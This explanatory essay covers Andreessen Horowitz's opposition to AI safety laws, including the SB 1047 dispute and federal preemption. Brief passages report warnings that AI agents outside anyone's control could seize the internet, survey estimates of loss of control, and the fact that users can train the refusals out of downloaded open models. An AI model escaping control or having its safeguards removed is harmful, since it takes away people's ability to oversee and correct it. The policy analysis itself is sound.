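# Andreessen Horowitz and venture capital's campaign against AI safety regulation

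## The firm's case against AI safety laws and its critics' case

Andreessen Horowitz is a Silicon Valley venture capital firm. It is usually called a16z, where 16 stands for the number of letters between the first and last in its name. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the web browser company Netscape, and Ben Horowitz, a former software executive, started the firm in 2009. According to Fortune (2026), it became known partly for investing in companies like Skype, Facebook and Twitter. A venture firm collects money from outside investors such as pension funds and university endowments, buys shares in young private companies, and hopes to sell its shares in a few of them years later for many times what it paid. It keeps a fee and a cut of the profit.

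In August 2024 Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told a California state senator that it had over $35 billion in committed capital, meaning money that investors have promised to its funds, and that those funds held stakes in nearly 100 AI developers. The firm has grown considerably since. In January 2026 it raised more than $15 billion, its largest total ever, including $1.7 billion for AI infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion across five funds for tech startup investments* (2026). All US venture firms together raised $66.1 billion in 2025, according to a preliminary count in Axios' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion for new funds* (2026). The Daily Star's *Andreessen Horowitz raises over $15 bln funding* put the firm's assets under management at over $90 billion, but that measure, unlike committed capital, normally includes gains in the value of holdings.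 Andreessen Horowitz's *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), a filing with the federal government, gives no updated number for its AI holdings and describes them only as "numerous."

Laws on AI developers directly affect this money. Required testing takes a developer's time and adds legal fees, and the risk of being sued lowers what a buyer will pay for the company. Many startups also build their products on models that other companies give away, so they suffer if a law makes those companies reluctant to release models for free.

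Since 2023 the firm has become one of the main opponents of laws that would require safety measures from the makers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time and usually among the most expensive to train. It wants lawmakers to punish harmful uses of AI instead and leave the development of models alone. It defends open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download, run and modify. In the 2024 debate most people called these models "open source." The firm's partners warn of regulatory capture, in which established firms shape the rules to keep competitors out, and they present themselves as the voice of "Little Tech," their name for startups. The campaign began with essays, then moved to a fight over a California bill, SB 1047, then to federal preemption (the overriding of state law by federal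 law on the same subject), and then to elections, through super PACs. These are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

### Whether anyone can test the danger

The first of the essays, *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), appeared in June 2023 and contains most of the arguments the firm has made since. Andreessen told an interviewer he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). The essay begins with AI's benefits. He predicts a patient tutor for every child, an assistant for every scientist, new medicines, faster growth, and even fewer deaths in war, because commanders with better advice would make fewer terrible decisions. He then considers five fears: that AI will kill us all, ruin society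 with harmful speech, take all the jobs, produce crippling inequality, and help bad people do bad things. He dismisses the first four and accepts the last.

Marc Andreessen makes two arguments against the fear that AI will cause human extinction. The first is that the fear rests on a category error. He argues that animals fight for survival because billions of years of evolution shaped them to, whereas AI is math and code that people build, own and control. Because it is not alive, he says, it has no goals and cannot want anyone dead. His second argument is that believers have not properly supported their claim. He asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. He says believers mostly reply that nobody can prove it won't happen, and that some propose remedies as drastic as airstrikes on data centers. He thinks people who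 ask for such drastic measures owe the public more than a conjecture.

The argument that AI is not alive is the weaker of the two. A chess program is not alive and wants nothing in the human sense, but it can still beat a human opponent. Safety researchers mostly worry about a system that skillfully pursues a badly chosen objective, which requires neither feelings nor a will to live. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, noted a related inconsistency in how it describes the same software, which is "infinitely compassionate" when it tutors children and mere code when somebody fears it. Andreessen also expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world," which is hard to reconcile with his comparison of it to a toaster.

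Andreessen's complaint about method deserves more respect, because nobody can test the extinction claim in advance. But his own forecasts can't be tested in advance either, including his assurance that technology "never will" destroy jobs, even in a world where machines can do all human work. Lawmakers have to rely on informed judgment about unprecedented events, and informed people are more worried than he allows. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences. More than half put at least a 10% chance on AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. The survey measures opinion rather than the risk itself, and a whole field can share a bias, but the result makes it hard to dismiss the worry as that of a cult, as Andreessen did. One way to recognize a danger zone is to test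 models for dangerous abilities before release, which safety laws can require.

Andreessen's view has not changed much since. In January 2026 the firm rebroadcast an old episode of its show about his second essay. That April, according to the summary accompanying Andreessen Horowitz's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he argued that utopians and doomers alike expect change to come too fast, given "the messy reality of 8 billion people." This is a better argument than the toaster comparison because people can check it against the actual pace of change. A month later, in *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*, Andreessen and Rogan (2026) discussed the public's growing fear of automation and surveillance, and Andreessen still expected the long-run effect to be overwhelmingly positive.

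The warnings have become more specific. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, called for a slowdown and warned that swarms of AI agents outside anyone's control could seize the internet, perhaps in as little as six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. Because it gives a timeframe, this warning comes closer to what Andreessen asked for in 2023, although the word "could" means it would not be proved false if six months passed without such a takeover.

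### The "black box" statement

Much of the case for caution rests on how little anyone can see inside these models. A large model contains billions of numbers, which an automatic training process adjusts without engineers choosing each one. Researchers can see what goes in and what comes out, but they cannot directly read the reasoning in between, so people call the model a black box.

In November 2023, a16z told President Biden in an open letter that this problem had been solved, and it later told the British Parliament the same. "Recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue," the firm wrote, as quoted in If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the companion website to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI. Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, repeated the claim on December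 6, 2023, in *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era*, a written statement to a US Senate forum. He wrote that advances by the industry "have now solved this problem" (Casado, 2023).

The sentence mattered to Casado's argument that open models do not need heavy regulation because thousands of outsiders can examine them and find the flaws. This works for ordinary open-source software because programmers can read the code. But the developer of an open-weight model publishes parameters, and people who cannot tell what the parameters do get much less from having them.

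If Anyone Builds It describes a 2024 experiment by Transluce, an independent laboratory, on one of Meta's small open models. The model, like others at the time, answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. The researchers recorded which internal activations were strongest as it answered and found that several were related to dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly. Open weights made it easy for outsiders to do this work, but explaining one mistake about decimals still took a specialist team and new tools, a year after a16z had declared the problem solved.

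Specialists rejected the claim at once. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of models, called it "massively against the scientific consensus," according to *Lies and deception*, a 2024 article by Lovely and Shakeel Hashim. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the letter, said he "hadn't proofread" it and that the statement was "clearly incorrect." Casado conceded, when pressed, that the claim was untrue, but Lovely and Hashim noted that he still had it pinned to the top of his Twitter page months later. *If Anyone Builds It* reports no known attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government. Both sources are hostile to a16z, but the claim appears in Casado's public Senate statement. Amodei still says that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models, according to Olson's *Anthropic's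 AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (2026).

The false sentence is awkward for a firm whose main complaint about its opponents was that they make alarming claims without data. In the same statement, Casado asked for "factual, data-driven analysis." Still, one false sentence does not refute the case against regulation.

### The price of delay

In October 2023 Andreessen moved from arguing that the other side's case was weak to arguing that giving in to it would do harm. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues that technology is the only source of growth that never runs out, and that nearly everything good depends on growth. He writes that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, so "any deceleration of AI will cost lives," and that letting people die by preventing an AI that would have saved them "is a form of murder."

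Andreessen's historical example is nuclear power. He argues that the West failed to build reactors on a large scale because of the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that a new technology must wait until its makers can show it is safe. He calls this perhaps the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. His general point is a good one. The victims of something harmful that a regulator approved can be identified, but people who die because a regulator delayed something useful never find out, so nobody complains on their behalf.

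Andreessen then lists the names under which, he says, a "mass demoralization campaign" has worked against technology for six decades, including "existential risk," "trust and safety," "sustainability," "tech ethics" and "risk management." In Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), a columnist thought the passage on saving lives would have made a powerful argument if he had stopped there, but that the list of enemies spoiled it. Some venture investors had already disagreed with his June essay. In Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, one agreed "100%" with his account of the benefits but disputed the rest.

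Andreessen argues that the public gains far more from new technology than investors do. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators capture only about 2% of the value their technologies create, with the other 98% going to everyone else. If that ratio holds for AI, a rule that costs an AI company one dollar of profit could cost the public 49 dollars. This is about the best reply the firm has to the charge that it is only protecting its own money.

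But Nordhaus's figure only describes how gains are divided between a technology's makers and its users. It doesn't measure harm to third parties, who neither sell the technology nor buy it. Suppose a product creates 100 units of value, of which its users get 98 and its maker keeps 2, and does 150 units of damage to bystanders. The split is still 98 to 2, but the world is 50 units worse off. Nordhaus would know this, since he won the Nobel prize in economics for his work on climate change, the textbook case of harm to third parties.

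The murder argument has a similar gap, because Andreessen counts the lives that delay would lose but not any that it might save. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI arrives a year late and 5 million people die as a result. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points (5 million divided by 8 billion). For someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10%, as many of the surveyed researchers do, that is about 1/160 of the risk.

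This test may be harder to pass than it looks. If the true risk is one in a million, no delay is worthwhile. A year's delay removes no risk if nobody does useful safety work in that time, and it could add risk if a less careful rival takes the lead. Counting future generations as well would make the threshold far lower. Most safety laws would delay AI by much less than a year, which shrinks both the benefit and the harm of delay.

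Andreessen would likely answer, as he does in his first essay, that no such probability has any scientific basis. Anyone can pick a small number, multiply it by 8 billion and justify almost any restriction, which is a real weakness in this style of reasoning. But D, the number of people next year's AI would save, is also a guess. Nobody has measured it, and Andreessen needs some estimate of it to call slowing down murder. If he excludes the probability from the calculation because it is a guess, he should exclude D as well.

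### Baptists, Bootleggers and Little Tech

Andreessen bases his account of who wants AI laws on how economists explain Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely believed that drink was ruining society. Bootleggers profited from it because it put their legal competitors out of business. In AI, he writes, the Baptists are the people who truly fear catastrophe, and the Bootleggers are chief executives who want the government to protect them from startups and open source. He adds that some apparent Baptists are really Bootleggers, because universities, think tanks and activist groups pay them to worry.

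Andreessen argues that the Bootleggers win in these coalitions. After the 2008 financial crisis, reformers wanted to shrink the banks that were "too big to fail," and Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010. By his account, the big banks bent the law to their purposes and are now much larger. This argument is stronger than the one about killer robots because it does not depend on the Baptists being wrong. They could be right about the danger and still end up with a law that does little except protect a cartel.

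A year later he and Horowitz turned it into a political program, *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024), which calls bad government policy the greatest threat to startups. They write that big companies, once startups themselves, "pull the rope ladder up behind them" with rules that newcomers cannot meet. They say the firm will support politicians who support Little Tech, oppose those who oppose it, and work in good faith with those in between, regardless of party or position on other issues.

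Andreessen Horowitz told the California senator that large software companies have "armies of lawyers" while startups must pay for outside counsel. A hypothetical compliance cost of $2 million would be negligible for Microsoft but would take up a tenth of the budget of a startup that spends $20 million a year. This argument assumes that the law applies to the startup. Legislators can exempt small companies, and much of the dispute over SB 1047 was about whether they had really done so.

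The division between Little Tech and Big Tech is also less clear than the name suggests. In its agenda, a16z objects to regulators stopping big companies from buying startups, and such sales are one of the main ways venture firms make money. In the 2023 essay, Andreessen wanted big AI companies, too, to build "as fast and aggressively as they can." When a16z signed an open letter defending open-weight models in July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta also signed, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not, The State of AI reported. Company size had little to do with that split, which was between open and closed models.

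Alexander gives three answers to the charge that the warnings are a commercial plot. First, experts with no tie to the big companies are just as worried as those who have one. Second, the company heads were giving the same warnings before they had companies, in some cases before there was an industry. Third, the plot would be a very stupid one. The second answer seems the strongest, since a motive cannot explain statements made before it existed. But these answers only address whether the people giving the warnings are sincere, and Andreessen's better point was that sincerity makes no difference to who profits in the end. Answering that point requires examining whom a particular law burdens.

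Andreessen's Bootlegger test also applies to him. If a think tank salary discredits someone's warnings about AI, then stakes in nearly 100 AI developers should discredit his reassurances. Jacobs makes this objection in his last note on the essay, where he says that Andreessen earns more the more AI succeeds and never examines his own motives. Andreessen does write that impugning motives "isn't sufficient" and that the arguments deserve an answer on their merits. His own arguments should be judged the same way.

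### Punishing misuse or preventing it

Andreessen comes closest to his critics in accepting that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He argues that the law already covers this danger, since hacking the Pentagon and making a bioweapon are crimes, and that legislators can ban any harmful use that is still legal. Andreessen Horowitz later cited federal statutes on weapons of mass destruction, biological weapons and computer attacks, and added that American regulation of technology typically begins when a product reaches consumers. The firm credits the country's success in part to this freedom to research and publish before regulation begins. Andreessen also wants governments and companies to use AI for defense, including against hackers and engineered diseases. He thinks banning AI would be hopeless, because it is not a rare material like plutonium and only a police state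 could keep people from it.

Two worries explain why the firm resists even modest rules. The first is that the rules will expand. In his years around social media, Andreessen watched limits on the worst content grow into demands for limits on much else, and he writes that the slippery slope "is not a fallacy, it's an inevitability." The second is that China will dominate AI, which Andreessen calls the greatest risk of all. Horowitz made a similar point when the firm announced its new funds in January 2026, saying it is "fundamentally important for humanity that America wins," according to The Daily Star.

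Critics answer first that some harms cannot be undone. A prosecutor can punish the maker of an engineered virus, but only after its release, and the threat of prison does little to deter someone who is ready to die. If a model causes a disaster that no user intended, there may be no criminal to charge. Open weights add to the danger, because a developer who discovers a dangerous ability after publishing a model cannot recall the copies. The risk of irreversible harm is why other laws make airlines and drug companies show that their products are safe before anyone gets hurt.

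One argument for leaving precautions to developers is that they know their models best, and most of the large ones have promised to test for dangerous abilities. But a company that spends three months on tests gives a three-month lead to a competitor that skips them, and it can drop its promise when keeping it becomes expensive. A statute holds both companies to the same standard, at least within its territory. It does nothing about a developer in China, so the firm's worry and the critics' worry conflict on this point, and neither side has an easy answer.

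The firm's financial interest matters here because a venture fund can lose no more than it put into a company, while a success may return that sum a hundred times over. It therefore pays the fund to back long shots. For most technologies that suits the public well enough, since a failed startup hurts hardly anyone besides its investors and staff. But if a technology could do catastrophic damage, the fund still risks only its stake, and other people bear the rest of the losses. This can lead even an entirely honest investor to accept more risk than the public would choose.

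Andreessen says that preventing AI-assisted crimes should come before punishing them, but he does not accept that prevention should include a legal duty on the people who build the models. In 2024, a California state senator put such a duty into a bill.

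## The dispute over California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democrat who represents San Francisco in the California Senate, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Legislators amended it ten times before passing it, so the accuracy of a claim about the bill depends on when it was made. People on both sides often argued about wording that had already changed.

Most of the dispute concerned the July 3 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, if that much computing cost over $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

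Before a developer trained such a model, the bill required it to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol that named the tests the developer would run. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm" and add reasonable safeguards. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million in damage. Developers also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, starting in 2028, hire an outside auditor every year. The bill did not require them to get a license from the state.

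No model on the market was large enough to be covered by the bill. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of the computing power needed to qualify.

### The campaign against the bill

On June 19, four weeks after the Senate passed the bill 32 to 1, a16z published an edited podcast interview with Anjney Midha, one of its general partners. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024) called the bill "blatant regulatory capture" and predicted that most startups would have to move to friendlier states or countries. He urged listeners to call their Assembly members. When the interviewer asked how he would regulate AI instead, he said there should be "zero liability at the model layer." No amendment could have met that demand, because the bill's purpose was to put duties on the people who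 build models.

Midha also falsely claimed that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for any of the dangers the bill listed. The June version required "reasonable assurance," which under the bill's definition "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty."

Other investors also opposed the bill. Y Combinator, a startup incubator, organized a letter from dozens of founders. The National Venture Capital Association wrote to the Assembly on August 6, warning that even a slight migration of startups out of California could hurt the state's tax revenue (NVCA, 2024). Its letter described an outdated version of the bill. It quoted a duty to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of hazardous capabilities, which was not in the July version, and placed the proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, in the department it had been in before legislators moved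 it in June.

According to Lovely and Hashim, a16z also hired one of Governor Gavin Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist and encouraged senior politicians to criticize the bill. They traced how errors about the bill spread. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in Fortune that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate open source, and did not disclose that a16z had invested in her $1 billion company. Several members of Congress told Newsom that the bill required developers to follow voluntary federal guidance, when it only required them to consider it. Nancy Pelosi cited Li and these members when she announced her opposition to the bill, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the same members. Li's readers should have known about the investment, though it does not show that she was insincere.

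On July 1, Wiener (2024) answered the two firms in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He objected to claims they had made in letters, podcasts and social media posts and on a website, and asked for detailed proposals, which he said neither had sent. Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, replied on August 2. In 14 pages, he attacked almost every part of the bill, as well as its constitutionality, but offered no alternative wording.

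### Whether the bill covered startups

Wiener wrote that startups were not covered. Ramaswamy replied that the bill had no exemption for them, which was true because coverage depended on the model, not the company's size. He added that several startups funded by a16z had received well over $100 million to train their models. Part of the disagreement was about what a startup is. Wiener contrasted startups with "large labs," but a venture firm may still call a company a startup after it has raised hundreds of millions of dollars.

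Ramaswamy exaggerated when he wrote that even early-stage startups "routinely exceed" the $100 million threshold. The threshold applied to the cost of computing for one model, not to everything a company raised or spent. A startup that spread $150 million evenly over five models would have stayed well below it. The trade association's own numbers also suggest that few startups could have reached it. NVCA counted over 850 Californian AI startups that had raised $31 billion in 2024, an average of about $36 million each, and a few very large companies probably pull that average up.

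He was also wrong that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The bill defined a developer as someone who did the original training of a covered model or fine-tuned one beyond the operations threshold. Ramaswamy listed GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 3.1 405B as existing models that he thought exceeded the fine-tuning threshold, but the fine-tuning clause did not apply to them because their makers had trained them from scratch.

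Midha and Ramaswamy, both of a16z, worried that the bill would reach more companies every year. Midha argued that better algorithms would soon let small models match the largest ones of 2024. This objection was fair for the version the Senate passed in May, which also covered models with similar performance, but Wiener had since dropped that clause. Without it, better algorithms would make a startup less likely to cross the bill's threshold, because they reduce the number of operations needed for training. Ramaswamy made a stronger case by pointing out that the computing used to train AI models was growing about fourfold a year. From 2027 the Frontier Model Division could also change the operations thresholds. It could not change the $100 million minimum, but in July that minimum did not apply to fine-tuning, so Ramaswamy had found a real gap in the bill.

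### Whether developers risked prison

The July version required a senior officer to certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that the company was complying. The certificate had to describe the critical harms the model might reasonably cause and the risk that the safety protocol would fail to prevent them. The Y Combinator letter warned that a developer who merely failed to foresee how people might misuse a model could go to jail.

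That was false, because perjury means lying under oath and an honest mistake about a model is not a lie. Ramaswamy conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" but argued that the clause would still do harm. He said officers would have to swear to guesses about the likelihood and size of disasters, so their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk, making the certificates useless. He cited research on financial reporting which found that, beyond a certain point, more disclosure makes analysts' decisions worse. This is a good argument against the clause, but it concerns bad paperwork rather than prison. He also complained that developers would have to certify risks before releasing their products, but the July version gave them until 30 days after release.

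### Whether the shutdown duty would end open-weight releases

A developer cannot shut down copies of a model that other people have downloaded, so a shutdown duty that included those copies would have made it unlawful to publish the weights of any covered model. Wiener replied that the duty applied only to models still in the developer's control, and that a recent amendment had made this "crystal clear."

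The amendment was less clear than that. It defined a full shutdown as stopping training, "a covered model," or all derivatives "controlled by a developer." Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the condition about control applied only to derivatives, but the bill classed an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative, so the condition did apply to a downloaded copy. Wiener's reading was better, though Ramaswamy had found careless drafting. The Assembly committee read the clause as Wiener did.

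Open-weight developers had more reason to worry about another part of the bill, which required the safety protocol to give reasonable assurance about derivatives as well as the original model. As the journalist Timothy Lee explained in Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, Meta trains its Llama models to refuse to help with cyberattacks and bomb-making, but anyone who downloads one can train the refusals away. If Meta had to give assurance about these modified copies, Lee wrote, the only way to comply might be not to release the weights. He compared this to making truck manufacturers certify that nobody will turn a truck into a bomb.

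The Assembly committee's analysts had a similar doubt. Under the bill, the original developer stayed responsible for a copy of its model until someone had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing used to train a model at the threshold. But far less training can change how a model behaves. According to leaked figures that the analysts thought roughly right, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI had reported that its models begin to behave differently after fine-tuning on what the analysts estimated at about 200,000 tokens, one 65-millionth as many. The analysts wrote that it was "not clear" a developer could guarantee safety over so wide a range of fine-tuning.

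Some supporters accepted that the bill might stop open releases. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, told Lee that if SB 1047 stopped a developer, the developer should have been stopped. That is right if the model could help someone start a pandemic, but much less convincing if it helps hackers and helps the people defending against them even more, which Lee thought quite possible. He could not tell whether a court would let a developer count such benefits in its favor.

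### Whether the liability was new

Wiener argued that the bill added very little liability. He wrote that anyone harmed by a model can already sue its developer under ordinary tort law, whereas under SB 1047 only the attorney general could sue, and only if the developer neglected its safety duties and "a catastrophe then occurs."

The part about a catastrophe was wrong, because the attorney general could seek a fine for a violation that had hurt nobody under both the bill as it stood when Wiener wrote and the July version. From 2026, the maximum fine would have been 10% of the cost of the model's computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones. A developer that had spent $200 million on computing could have owed $20 million for a first violation, such as an inadequate safety protocol.

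Ramaswamy was therefore right that the bill created new liability, but he exaggerated it. He warned that startups might suddenly lose a model they relied on if the attorney general ordered its developer to shut it down. Only a court could order that, and only if the model had caused injury, damage or theft or was an imminent threat to public safety. He also argued that existing tort law puts little liability on software developers, and quoted a California ruling that bars some negligence claims where the parties have a contract. That ruling concerns purely economic losses, so it wouldn't apply to someone who was injured when a cyberattack cut off a hospital's power and who had no contract with the model's developer.

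### What the August amendments changed

In August Wiener accepted many changes that Anthropic had proposed, and the California Legislature sent the final text to the governor in September.

| | July 3 version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's annual report | Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance, without the perjury clause |
| Regulator | Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | No division; a nine-member board approves the rules of a state agency |
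| Standard for the safety protocol | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Fine-tuning that makes a company a developer | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | At least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing over $10 million |
| Shutdown duty | Mentions control only for derivatives | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |
| Fines for breaking the safety rules | For any violation | Only if the violation causes harm or an imminent risk |
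| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |

Most of these changes made the bill milder, and several addressed complaints in Ramaswamy's letter. He had also warned that competitors could obtain trade secrets through public records requests. The final version exempted the safety protocols from such requests, although developers had to publish a redacted copy.

The policy writer Dean Ball had opposed the bill from the start and still did. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, he argued that the Frontier Model Division survived "in all but name" and that the bill demanded safety standards that did not yet exist. He was largely right about the regulator, since the state could still issue safety guidance and change the operations thresholds. His complaint about standards was common. Andrew Ng, a pioneer of machine learning, had said at a Y Combinator event that he would have a hard time knowing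 how to comply. The final bill told courts to consider, among other things, whether a developer had followed its own protocol and how that protocol compared with those of its peers. Ball feared that after a disaster a developer would be liable almost regardless of what it had done.

He made one mistake of his own, writing that a model's "precise instructions" for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure would count as a critical harm. They would count only if the attack caused mass casualties or $500 million in damage. His main objection, which did not depend on misreading the bill, was that laws should respond to known facts rather than forecasts. He did not think releasing untested models was wildly irresponsible yet, but he granted that if it became so, the amended bill would be among the lightest ways to deal with it.

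### Three companies under the bill

Understanding AI estimated that 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million in 2024. At that rate, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $30 million. These figures can be used to estimate how the bill would have affected particular companies.

A startup that spent $20 million training a model from scratch could have used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, so it would have had no safety duties under either version of the bill.

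Both the July and final versions of SB 1047 would have covered a startup that spent $120 million on computing for a single training run, enough for about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, even if it had only 50 employees. Under the July version, an officer who lied in the company's certificate would have risked prosecution for perjury, and a first violation could have cost the company $12 million even if nobody got hurt. The final version dropped the perjury clause and required harm or an imminent risk for the fine, but it started the audits two years earlier. Midha had called it an open question whether expenses such as salaries and data counted, but the bill counted only computing. If the $120 million included those expenses, the computing might have cost less than $100 million, and neither version would have applied.

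Whether SB 1047's fine-tuning clause could apply to a company that fine-tuned a downloaded model depended on the model. Llama 3.1 405B was the most powerful open-weight model released up to July 2024, and Meta had trained it with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, too few for it to be a covered model. No amount of fine-tuning it could have brought a company under the clause. If Meta's next model had crossed the threshold, a company that spent $500,000 on fine-tuning it would still have had no duties under either version of the bill, because it would have needed to spend about $30 million to become a developer. The $10 million minimum that legislators added in August therefore made no difference at 2024 prices. It would have protected fine-tuners later if computing had become much cheaper or the state had lowered the operations threshold.

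### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 by 48 votes to 16, according to FastDemocracy. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, citing concerns about which models it covered (Foley & Lardner, 2024). He argued in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. This second objection is close to a16z's view that the law should regulate how AI is used, but the first is nearly the opposite of the firm's complaint that the bill would reach too many developers.

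The evidence that lobbying caused the veto is circumstantial. The firm had hired someone close to Newsom, and prominent Democrats had repeated some of the campaign's claims. Resistance among legislators had also grown. Only one of the 33 senators who voted in May opposed the bill, compared with 16 of the 64 Assembly members who voted in August, even though the bill was milder by then. But these votes took place in different chambers. Newsom also heard from opponents with their own reasons, including OpenAI and the California Chamber of Commerce, and he may simply have agreed with some of their arguments.

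Newsom's actions after the veto suggest that he had not adopted the firm's position. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), he convened a working group to develop a policy framework for regulating frontier models, and a year later he signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which, like SB 1047, put duties on developers.

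## The effort to replace state AI laws with a federal rule

SB 1047 was one state's bill, and a16z could not expect to defeat every bill like it. Through federal preemption, Congress could block state AI laws across the country, even if it passed no AI rules of its own. In early 2025 a16z wrote that a patchwork of state laws on AI development would interfere with a national AI strategy. That November, Andreessen posted on X that "a 50-state patchwork is a startup killer," according to the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on government.

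### What a patchwork costs a startup

A patchwork of state laws multiplies the legal costs that the firm had complained of in California. The venture investor Joe Lonsdale, in *Why Congress Should Protect AI Startups*, argues that a medical startup might not bother to hire counsel in dozens of states, while Amazon and Google will. He adds that the biggest companies are "thrilled" by the idea. But the head of at least one leading AI company, OpenAI's Sam Altman, joined Andreessen in supporting a ten-year ban on state AI laws, *Congress might block state AI laws for a decade* (Bellan and Zeff, 2025) reported.

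*As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), an article by the startup advocacy group Engine, makes the argument more carefully. Engine blames inconsistency between state laws rather than any single rule. Suppose a startup with $20 million in annual revenue has customers in 12 states and pays lawyers $50,000 a year for each state. It would spend $600,000 a year, or 3% of its revenue. If all 12 states had the same rule, it might pay little more than $50,000. Engine also counted more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states in 2026, but most bills never pass, and startups only have to comply with those that do.

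The firm's best numbers come from a European study cited in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025). The study found that small companies' profits fell 12% after the European Union's privacy law took effect, compared with less than 5% at large companies. But that law replaced differing national laws with a single rule for the whole union. The study suggests that regulation can hurt small companies more than large ones, which a badly written federal law could also do.

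In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, Gabriel Weinberg writes that he has seen no systematic evidence that state AI laws have materially slowed innovation. He says the broader laws that reach smaller companies mostly require transparency and consumer notices.

### Which state laws reach a startup

Three states have passed laws aimed at frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in SB 1047. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework.

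New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the New York law will require developers with over $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These laws differ but hardly conflict. For example, a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's usual deadline.

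A startup with $20 million in revenue that sells software for screening job applicants, built on another company's model, would have no obligations under these laws because it has not trained a frontier model. If it had used investors' money to train one, at a cost of roughly $100 million in computing at 2024 prices, its revenue would still exempt it from publishing a safety framework in California or New York, and Illinois requires audits only of large developers. California would require it to report serious incidents and to publish a few facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. a16z's own proposal for a federal law asks developers to publish nearly the same facts.

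The claim that state laws kill startups therefore depends on other laws. Perault, who is a16z's head of AI policy, and Ramaswamy name two measures besides an early version of the RAISE Act. One is AB 1018, a California bill that would make developers pay for outside audits and evaluate whether their systems treat some groups worse than others. The other is Colorado's SB 205, enacted in 2024. Engine's *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* adds a Virginia bill that Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed because of its burden on small firms without legal departments.

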